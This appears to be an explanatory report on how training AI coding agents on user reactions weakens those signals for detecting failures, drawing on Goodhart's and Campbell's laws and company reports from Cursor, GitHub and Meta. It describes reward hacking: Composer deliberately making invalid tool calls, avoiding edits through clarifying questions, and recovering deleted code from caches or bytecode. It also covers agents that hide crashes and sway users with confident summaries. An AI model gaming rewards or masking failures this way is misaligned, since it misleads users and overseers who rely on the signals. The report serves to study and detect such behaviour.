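# Keeping usage signals able to reveal AI agent failures after training on them

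## Usage signals, failure detection and the laws of Campbell and Goodhart

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands, as well as answering in text. Companies that sell agents seldom know whether a given task came out right, because somebody would have to check the work. But they do log what each user did next. A usage signal is one of these recorded actions, taken as a hint of how well the agent did. Companies use usage signals to look for failures, and some also train the next version of the agent on them, which can make them less useful for finding failures.

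### One session and the signals it leaves

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a discount code field to their online shop's checkout page. The agent edits four files and reports that the feature works. The developer skims the changes and clicks "accept" (acceptance). The page then crashes, so the developer pastes the error message into the chat (a dissatisfied follow-up), and the agent fixes the fault. The developer also reverses one edit, a colour change nobody had asked for (an undo). A week later the other three edits are still in place (edit persistence), and a month later the developer still uses the product (user retention). Some companies call both of these "retention", so the full names are needed to tell them apart.

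Suppose also that the new code applies the discount twice whenever a customer reloads the page, and the developer never notices. The crash was a visible failure, meaning one the user can notice when reacting to the work, but the double discount is an invisible failure and is counted as good work under both edit persistence and user retention.

Each of these signals needs a definition before anyone can count it. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor, a company whose code editor has a built-in agent, defines two of them. Cursor measures edit persistence with "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For follow-ups, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether they are satisfied. It counts a user who moves on to the next feature as satisfied, but not one who pastes a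 stack trace (the list of function calls that a crashing program prints). By that measure, the shop session went badly and then ended well.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project on simulating the users of coding agents, used a language model to find replies in which the user corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it or redirects it because of what it did. Questions that cast doubt on one of the agent's choices count, even if they are polite, but giving the next step after the agent has finished or answering its question does not.

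### How a signal becomes a reward, and how it decides releases

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an action, a scoring rule gives the action a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly scored actions more likely. The crudest reward based on usage signals adds a point when the user accepts an edit and subtracts one when the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Many sessions leave no clear reaction, so a company can first train a second model, called a reward model, on past reactions to predict how a person would judge a piece of work. Its prediction then serves as the reward, even for work that no user reacted to.

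Cursor trains its Composer model on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects user interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, computes new weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. One round takes about five hours, and user feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. If the shop's accountant finds the double discount at the end of the quarter, a loop this fast will have trained the model on that session's reward months earlier.

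Companies also use usage signals to choose which version of a product to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. Heule and Katz report that Cursor tests variants of its harness (the prompts, tools and other software around the model) this way, using measures that include Keep Rate and the language model's reading of users' replies. Jackson and colleagues also reported results from an A/B test of Composer, measuring edit persistence, dissatisfied follow-ups and latency.

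A team that A/B tests forty variants and ships the one with the highest edit persistence has optimized for edit persistence, though more slowly than a training run would and without changing any weights. A target signal is therefore any usage signal used to compute the reward or to choose which version ships.

### Telling sessions apart and telling versions apart

A signal's diagnostic value is how well it separates failed sessions from successful ones, or worse versions of an agent from better ones. A signal can do either without doing the other.

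Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 sessions failed, and that users sent a dissatisfied follow-up in 60 of the failed sessions and in 90 of the 900 successful ones. The sensitivity of this signal, the share of failed sessions that it flags, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of successful sessions that it leaves unflagged, is 90%. Someone reviewing the flagged sessions also needs to know the precision, the share of them that really failed, which is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Precision depends on how common failure is. If the agent improves until only 20 sessions in 1,000 fail, and users react as before, then only 12 of the 110 flagged sessions are real failures. Precision falls to about 11%, although sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

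Precision is much easier to estimate from real logs than sensitivity. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns that showed up in developer pushback. A second pass checked each flag against the conversation and kept only 53.9% of them. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and put their precision at 93%, so careful filtering can make the flags trustworthy. The study does not measure the share of all failures that drew pushback, because it leaves out cases in which the developer silently rejected the output or repaired the code by hand, and a failure that nobody noticed leaves no pushback to find. Estimating that share, which is the sensitivity that matters here, requires knowing whether the agent failed in sessions where nobody objected.

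Pushback is also very common in sessions that end well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users of Claude Code, the agent behind most of the data, interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts. A language model graded whole sessions for success from 0 to 100, and gave 87.5% of them 50 or more. A single correction is therefore weak evidence that a session failed. The grades may be too high, though, because the grader worked from the conversation and a summary of the agent's actions, and would probably have missed any fault that didn't surface there.

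This invented example compares two versions of an agent over 10,000 sessions each. Users send a dissatisfied follow-up after 80% of visible failures and after 5% of all other sessions, including invisible failures.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Invisible failures | 0 | 600 |
| Successful sessions | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | 1,250 | 1,175 |
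| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of flagged sessions that failed | 64% | 64% |

Version B fails 50% more often than version A but draws 6% fewer complaints, so it wins the A/B test. Complaints still help identify failures within version B, where a failed session is ten times as likely as a successful one to produce a complaint. A team that reads the sessions with complaints every week won't notice the higher failure rate either, because 64% of those sessions are real failures under both versions. The additional failures are in the sessions without a complaint, of which 2.3% failed under version A and 8.5% under version B.

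Baumann and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern when comparing ways of working rather than versions. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's code survived into the user's commits (the saved changes to a project), compared with 55.9% where human and agent wrote the code together. The vibe-coded commits also introduced about three times as many security findings per line, according to an automatic code scanner. Edit persistence can therefore be higher where the code is less safe. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival may reflect better-targeted work or less scrutiny by the user. The tasks probably differed as well, so the comparison does not show that low scrutiny caused the gap.

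Conversely, a signal that is useless for any single session can still rank versions. Amplitude's *The eval signal that predicts 3x agent retention* gives the company's own figures for established users of its agent, grouped by how their sessions had gone. Over four weeks, users with clean successes returned at rates 3% to 5% above the average, and users whose sessions had hit a dead end returned at rates 1% to 4% below it. These differences are too small to identify individual failed sessions. But suppose that users come back after 60% of successful sessions and 58% of failed ones. A version that fails 10% of the time then has a return rate of 59.8%, and one that fails 30% of the time has a rate of 59.4%. With a million independent sessions for each version, that gap is nearly six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

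This only works if the versions don't differ in any other way that brings users back. In Cursor's test of Composer, latency fell by 10.3%, and a faster agent could easily please users even if the code it writes is no better.

### Goodhart's law

Both kinds of diagnostic value can change once a company starts optimizing for a signal. Economists and social scientists encountered this problem in the 1970s with monetary policy and public programmes.

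Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the economic version in 1975 at a conference in Sydney. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, lists a paper on British monetary management as the law's first appearance. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) give its wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

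In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. There are several measures of that quantity, and each country tended to target the one that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures countries had chosen as targets.

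Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it is weak support for the claim that every target must fail. Some of the pattern may be a selection effect, since a relationship picked for having the best record will often do worse afterwards whether or not anyone reacts to the choice. Goodhart's explanation was that people change their behaviour to meet the target. He added that the authorities who set a target also like to see it met, and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim success. A product team whose plan for the year is to raise edit persistence has much the same incentive.

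### Campbell's law

In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed two laws that he called pessimistic. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on the indicator become, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

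One of Campbell's examples resembles training an agent on a reward. Schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that such tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but lose this value when the score becomes the goal of teaching.

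Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, are another example. Some corrupted the number by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Some also corrupted justice by helping burglars get lighter sentences in exchange for confessions to other unsolved burglaries, probably including ones the burglars had not committed.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that used to correlate with something people cared about stops doing so once it is used for control. Campbell's law also covers the corruption of the indicator, but adds that the activity being measured gets worse. For a coding agent, Goodhart's law would apply if acceptance no longer separated good edits from bad ones. The second part of Campbell's law would apply if training on acceptance also made the edits worse, for instance because the agent learned to write reassuring summaries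 instead of running the tests. The first problem could occur without the second, leaving a company with a decent agent whose failures acceptance no longer reveals.

The agent case differs from both original cases in who adapts to the target. Contractors and police officers knew about the target and had their own reasons to meet it. A model can adapt without such a motive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward. The users whose clicks make up the signal may not know that a target exists.

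### Strathern's sentence

The most commonly quoted version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that it referred there to examination performance. McIntyre (2000) credits Strathern with restating the law more succinctly and more generally, following earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

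The sentence leaves open what the measure was good for. In the invented comparison above, complaints still helped find some failed sessions but became misleading for choosing between versions. *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* (2012), on the economist John Kay's website, has a paraphrase closer to what a monitoring team needs. It says that a measure adopted as a target loses the "information content" that made it seem relevant. A team can measure information content before and after training, and the loss can be partial.

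Optimizing a measure can help at first, which is consistent with all of these statements. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimizing a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which further optimization does nothing or does harm. Training on usage signals may well make an agent better for quite a while. But the signal keeps rising after the agent stops improving, so a team that watches only the signal cannot detect the change.

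An outside evaluator uncovered the teaching to the test in Texarkana, and Campbell wanted institutions to build in more such watchdogs. He also pointed out that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though voting had far more safeguards against fraud. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. An AI company that trains on its users' reactions needs an equivalent of that evaluator or census that can still find the agent's failures after the usage signals have gone into the reward.

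## How a usage signal stops revealing failures

A usage signal used as a training target can stop revealing failures in four ways. The company may select so hard on a noisy signal that the agent versions it keeps differ in score mostly by luck. Training may remove the failures that users notice and leave the ones they don't. The agent may learn to exploit the way the company collects or scores the data. Or it may learn to change how users react without improving its work.

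These routes don't correspond one-to-one with the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, explains the variants with height and basketball. Tall people tend to play better, but height predicts skill imperfectly, so a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 (regressional Goodhart). The relationship breaks down at extreme heights (extremal). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller has mistaken a correlation for a cause (causal). Players who know that scouts want height may lie about theirs (adversarial).

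*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. For finding failures, it is more useful to ask what has changed: the versions left to compare, the failures left to find, the records, or the users.

### Selecting on a noisy measure

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ. G is a candidate's true quality, M is its measured quality, and ξ is the discrepancy between them, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume to be independent of G. For example, the candidates could be a thousand variants of a coding agent, with edit persistence as M, and a company could keep the top fraction α of them by M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine how ρ_α, the correlation between M and G among the variants kept, changes as α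 shrinks.

Suppose that G and ξ both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and that M and G correlate at 0.7 across all the variants. Psychologists who study admission tests have a formula for this situation, because universities only see the later grades of the applicants they admitted. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out Thorndike's version, which estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. Turned round, it gives the correlation after selection:

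r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation across all variants, and u is the standard deviation of M among the kept variants divided by its standard deviation among all variants. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter around the line, which holds in the normal case. For the top 10%, u is 0.41, so r = 0.41 × 0.7 / √(0.51 + 0.08), or about 0.37.

| Variants kept | u | Correlation of M with G | Average true quality (standard deviations above the mean of all variants) |
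|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.87 |

Quality keeps rising as the company selects more strictly, but among the top 1% of variants the measure accounts for less than a tenth of the remaining variation in quality. The measure also overstates how good the finalists are on average. If its correlation with quality is 0.7, only 49% of their measured advantage reflects higher quality.

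Real scores behave in much the same way. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation was 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula above predicts.

Selecting on a measure makes it less informative about differences among the options selected, but doesn't damage the measure itself. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who passed. If the company accidentally shipped a version far worse than any of the finalists, edit persistence would still reveal it, because that comparison would again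 cover a wide range of quality. But edit persistence would be a poor guide to which finalist is best, and could easily miss a modest decline. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this kind of loss the most benign of the four variants, and advises people who face only this one to keep choosing the option with the highest measured value.

### Heavy tails, and errors that favour bad work

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are rare. An error of six standard deviations is about 245 times less likely than one of five, so a variant with an extraordinary score probably combines high quality with a fairly large error. Some distributions have heavier tails. Under a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of the error, an error of 6 is about half as likely as an error of 5, so error alone can produce extraordinary scores.

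El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several such cases with G spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, ρ_α falls to exactly zero once selection is strict enough, and selecting more strictly after that neither raises nor lowers the average quality of the selected candidates. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, ρ_α becomes negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. As selection gets stricter, average quality rises at first and then falls back to what the company would have got by choosing at random.

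A negative correlation among the winners follows from how power laws behave. Suppose the density of errors falls with the fourth power and the company keeps every variant that scores at least 5. A worthless variant (G = 0) needs an error of at least 5 to pass, while one of the best (G = 1) needs only 4. Under this power law, errors above a threshold exceed it by half the threshold on average. The errors of the worthless variants that pass therefore average 7.5, as do their scores, while the best variants that pass have an average error of 6 and an average score of 7.

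For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. That fraction is about half when the correlation is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. The rule comes from a limiting argument, so it is only a rough warning. Still, it means that a high correlation in last year's data does not by itself make it safe to pick the top 1%.

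The assumption that errors are independent of quality is doubtful for agents. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it. The paper calls the outcome "benign" when the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising, as in the table above. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome stays benign even if the two are correlated. The paper's other example has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the goal is low. In that case, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is a single, specially constructed example, but it shows that the thickness of the tail doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

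Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that even normally distributed errors can do this kind of harm if they vary most on bad outputs. Suppose good and bad outputs are equally common, good ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 2 is twice as likely to be good as bad, but one that scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad as good. An agent whose most confident summaries accompany its least tested code would produce errors like these. A team that checked the signal only on ordinary scores would find nothing wrong and so be exposed to extremal Goodhart.

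### Visible failures go and invisible ones stay

Unlike selecting among existing versions, training changes what the agent does, so it can change which kinds of failure remain. Suppose users reject the work after 90% of visible failures and 10% of all other sessions, including those with invisible failures, and that these rates stay the same after training. Here are 1,000 sessions before training and two ways they could look afterwards.

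| | Before training | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful sessions | 850 | 940 | 840 |
| Visible failures | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Invisible failures | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| All failures | 150 | 60 | 160 |
| Sessions users reject | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| Acceptance | 82% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Failures users reject | 95 | 14 | 24 |
| Share of failures that rejection catches | 63% | 23% | 15% |

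Training has turned 90 visible failures into successes in case A, but into invisible failures in case B, where ten sessions that used to succeed now fail invisibly as well. In the online shop, for instance, the agent could stop the checkout page from crashing by repairing the fault, or by wrapping the code in an error handler that hides the crash and silently drops the order. The developer accepts either edit, so both earn the same reward.

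Acceptance in this example equals 90% minus 0.8 times the share of sessions that fail visibly. Invisible failures don't affect it, so it is the same for an agent with 60 failures and one with 160 if both have the same number of visible failures. The share of failures that users reject equals 10% plus 0.8 times the share of failures that are visible. Once no visible failures remain, users reject failed sessions as often as successful ones, so a rejection carries no information about whether the session failed.

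Sensitivity therefore falls even when the agent improves. In case A, users are as alert as before and the agent does nothing deceptive, but users can't see five-sixths of the remaining failures. A company can't conclude from falling sensitivity that training has gone wrong, or from rising acceptance that it has gone well. Precision, the share of rejected sessions that are real failures, doesn't settle the question either, because it is 13% in case A and 22% in case B, where the agent is worse.

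This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a shared cause intervention, a form of causal Goodhart. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests correlated partly because some pupils had these skills and others didn't. Once everyone has them, the correlation is likely to fall, although the pupils may be no worse off. Similarly, a visible fault causes both the failure and the rejection, so training that removes such faults removes most of the link between them.

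*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small language model that learns from its users' feedback, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also points out that outcomes a user could not see at the time may show up later, as a returned item or a cancelled booking. These later signs could reveal some failures, but probably too late for a training loop that takes five hours.

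### Exploiting how the company collects or scores the data

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage. One direct way is to exploit how the reward is calculated. Suppose a company computes the acceptance rate as accepted edits divided by offered edits. The agent used to offer an edit for each of 1,000 requests, and users accepted 820. It now offers none for the 200 hardest requests, and users accept 720 of the other 800. The acceptance rate has risen from 82% to 90%, but users accept 100 fewer edits.

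An agent can also exploit the way replies are scored. A scorer like Cursor's treats moving on to the next feature as a sign of satisfaction, so an agent that ended every turn by proposing a new feature could score well before anyone had tested the last one. Learned reward models have similar weaknesses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model can learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

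Manheim and Garrabrant call it metric manipulation when somebody sets a measure directly without changing anything else. If a teacher changes pupils' grades, the pupils haven't learned any more, and the grades become a less accurate measure of who has learned what. When an agent manipulates the measure in response to an incentive, they class the manipulation as adversarial and call it the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In a training run, the company similarly supplies an incentive, and the agent finds a way to earn it that the company hadn't considered.

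*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately. It warned that its results might not hold once models could. But a model can arrive at bookkeeping tricks by accident.

This route often leaves traces in data the company already has. In the example above, the number of requests without an edit would jump from 0 to 200. But someone has to think to check that number, and a rising acceptance rate gives them no reason to.

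### Changing the user's reaction instead of the work

An agent can also raise acceptance by influencing the user. A confident summary with a list of passing tests may persuade a developer to accept an edit without opening the page. If the agent's work stays the same as before training, with 150 failures in 1,000 sessions, but users now reject only 18% of visible failures, acceptance rises to 89.2%, as in cases A and B. Users then reject 15% of all failures. The same acceptance rate can therefore occur with 60, 150 or 160 failures.

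Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, another form of causal Goodhart. The quality of the work affects the user's impression, which affects whether they click. If something else sets the impression, the click no longer depends on the quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version of this feedback with a recommendation algorithm. The user has a fixed underlying preference, but what they say they want drifts towards what the algorithm has shown them. The researchers drew 100,000 settings of the algorithm at random and gave each two scores, a "measure" that underestimated how easily past recommendations sway the user and a "goal" that used the true value. The two scores correlated at 0.8, but the setting that ranked first on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as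 suggestive rather than compelling because they chose its assumptions. It still shows how testing on a fixed set of past reactions can miss a problem that arises only when the system changes the people reacting to it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that such a loop can also run from one round of training to the next. Developers who have learned to skim the agent's work will supply the rewards for the next version. Their other reactions also become less informative, because they have to notice a fault before they undo an edit or complain about it. The team would therefore gain little by using complaints instead of acceptance as its warning signal.

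### When optimizing a proxy does help

Training on an imperfect reward often does make a model better, and the theory gives fairly specific conditions under which to expect this.

Light-tailed error is one of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training with the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility when errors are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

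Gui and colleagues tested a related question on real answers, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers were no less likely to be correct than average. That is good evidence for the optimists, but all six exceptions were in code generation. With one reward model, choosing from two answers worked best, and choosing from 32 made the chosen program correct 5.9 percentage points less often. With three others, selecting by score from any number of answers did worse than picking at random. These were learned reward models rather than rewards computed from clicks, but the results should still concern companies that sell coding agents.

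A second condition is that optimization stays moderate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. As training increased the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point (a measure of how much its output probabilities had changed), the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then declined. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which says that however little information about the true goal goes into the reward, optimizing some flawed reward still improves on current performance, provided that the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

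The harm from wrong rewards also depends on the starting model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified setting that wrong rewards do little harm when they fall on outputs the model hardly ever produces. An agent that almost never hides errors is therefore unlikely to quickly learn to hide them. But the longer training runs, the rarer the output must have been at the start for this to hold, so companies that repeatedly retrain on live traffic can't rely on it much. Shang and colleagues also find that some wrong rewards speed up learning. When users reject an edit that mostly works, for example, the reward is too low, but this may stop training from settling on such edits.

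Training on a proxy often improves true performance at first, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a toy problem where the true reward begins at 0.31. Optimizing one raises the true reward to 0.67 before it falls back to 0.40, while optimizing the other lowers it from the first step. Training on a reward can also make work worse even if the reward predicted good work beforehand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious part, and constructs a case with two possible outputs in which the reward looks predictive but training on it lowers the true acceptance rate.

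Maier and colleagues conclude from results like these that optimization should be limited. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or say in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. This seems too strong for a coding agent, since people can check whether a particular discount code works, and a company that checks enough sessions can estimate how reliable its highest-scoring work is. But the estimate may not hold beyond the sample. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top 1% of scores has almost no effect until the company is choosing from around a hundred candidates, so a quality curve that is still rising at 32 candidates doesn't reliably predict what will happen at 1,000.

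## What companies reported after training on user reactions

GitHub, Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described what happened when they optimized a product for its users' reactions. Only Cursor's Composer is a full agent; the others are chatbots and tools that suggest the next lines of code as a developer types. The accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, so they can only cover failures that somebody noticed.

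### Code completion at GitHub and Cursor

*The road to better completions* says GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub later realized that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that closes a bracket is nearly always right and takes one keystroke to accept, so a model can score well by offering many of them while saving the developer almost no work. GitHub says feedback from developers led it to change its approach.

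The company then also optimized for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested code that developers accept and leave in place. This measure is a form of edit persistence that gives more weight to longer suggestions. A later model increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The two figures together are better evidence than either alone, since a model that only shortened its suggestions would probably have raised the acceptance rate but reduced the number of retained characters.

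Counting characters can instead encourage overlong completions, and an early version trained with reinforcement learning did produce long completions padded with comments. The new usage signal was probably not the direct cause, since GitHub describes the reward as covering quality, relevance and helpfulness, and mentions neither acceptance nor retained characters. But the signal might still have hidden the problem. An unnecessary comment doesn't break the code, so a developer who accepts the completion may well leave it in, and its characters then count as retained. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments, but does not say how it discovered the padding.

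Copilot also has a feature that predicts a developer's next edit. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions* describes training it with a large reasoning model as the grader and regularly revising the grading criteria after reviewing the trained model's output. GitHub uses user reactions to choose which model to release. Its A/B tests compare candidates on how often developers accept or hide suggestions, so acceptance is a target signal here too. Nearly thirty candidates failed to beat the May 2025 model over the summer before one succeeded in November, and part of that model's lead is probably due to chance because it was picked from so many.

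Cursor trained Tab, its completion tool, with a reward that depends directly on whether users accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

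Both companies report changes in how often the tool makes a suggestion and in the acceptance rate. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for how many suggestions developers accepted, assuming the groups compared had the same number of opportunities.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
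| GitHub next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Almost all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This is a real benefit, since both companies wanted it and GitHub's developers had complained about too many suggestions. But it is weak evidence that the accepted code was any better. Neither company reports how often accepted suggestions turned out to be wrong, and Tab's reward for an accepted suggestion is 0.75 whether the code is correct or has a bug the developer overlooked.

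### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer learns from live traffic in the five-hour loop described earlier. In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, edit persistence rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no error margins for these figures and do not publish the reward formula. Since the reward comes from users' responses, it probably overlaps with both measures. If so, the test mainly confirms that training improved what it rewarded.

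Cursor's report on Composer also describes two reward hacks. In one, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command, and Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a good result gets a reward of 1 and a bad one −1, and the agent succeeds at some kind of task 30% of the time. A real attempt then gets −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets no reward or penalty because it is left out of the training data. Training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

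The other hack was harder to tell from good behaviour, because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have fallen steeply without intervention. Tab can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but its reward makes acting worthwhile once the chance of acceptance passes 25%.

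Edit persistence would have been a poor way to detect this problem, because an agent that stops proposing risky changes should score higher on it, like the agent in the earlier example that skipped hard requests. Cursor noticed the problem because it monitored how often Composer made any edits. It then changed the reward, and the editing rate stabilized.

### Whether real users make hacks harder to hide

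Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live traffic makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with". They say a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report.

The argument is true by definition if the reward "truly captures what users want", but a reward hack is a case in which it doesn't. A user's annoyance affects the reward only if the company logs it, keeps the session and scores it as bad, and users aren't annoyed by failures they don't notice. Developers whose task ended in a broken tool call were presumably displeased, but Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples. Developers who wanted an edit and got an unnecessary question may have been annoyed too, but the reward still favoured asking.

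A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Real users notice problems that benchmarks miss, and they often complain through channels that don't feed the reward, as developers using Copilot did about short suggestions. Their complaints help only if someone at the company monitors those channels and is willing to act even when the target signal looks good.

Companies can also catch more failures in simulated training than Cursor's argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes synthetic tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a deleted feature and is rewarded for passing tests. In one run, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring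 agents, without relying on user complaints.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has published much fuller figures. Users of its Meta AI chatbot add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction, to about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it was associated with user retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of replies with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

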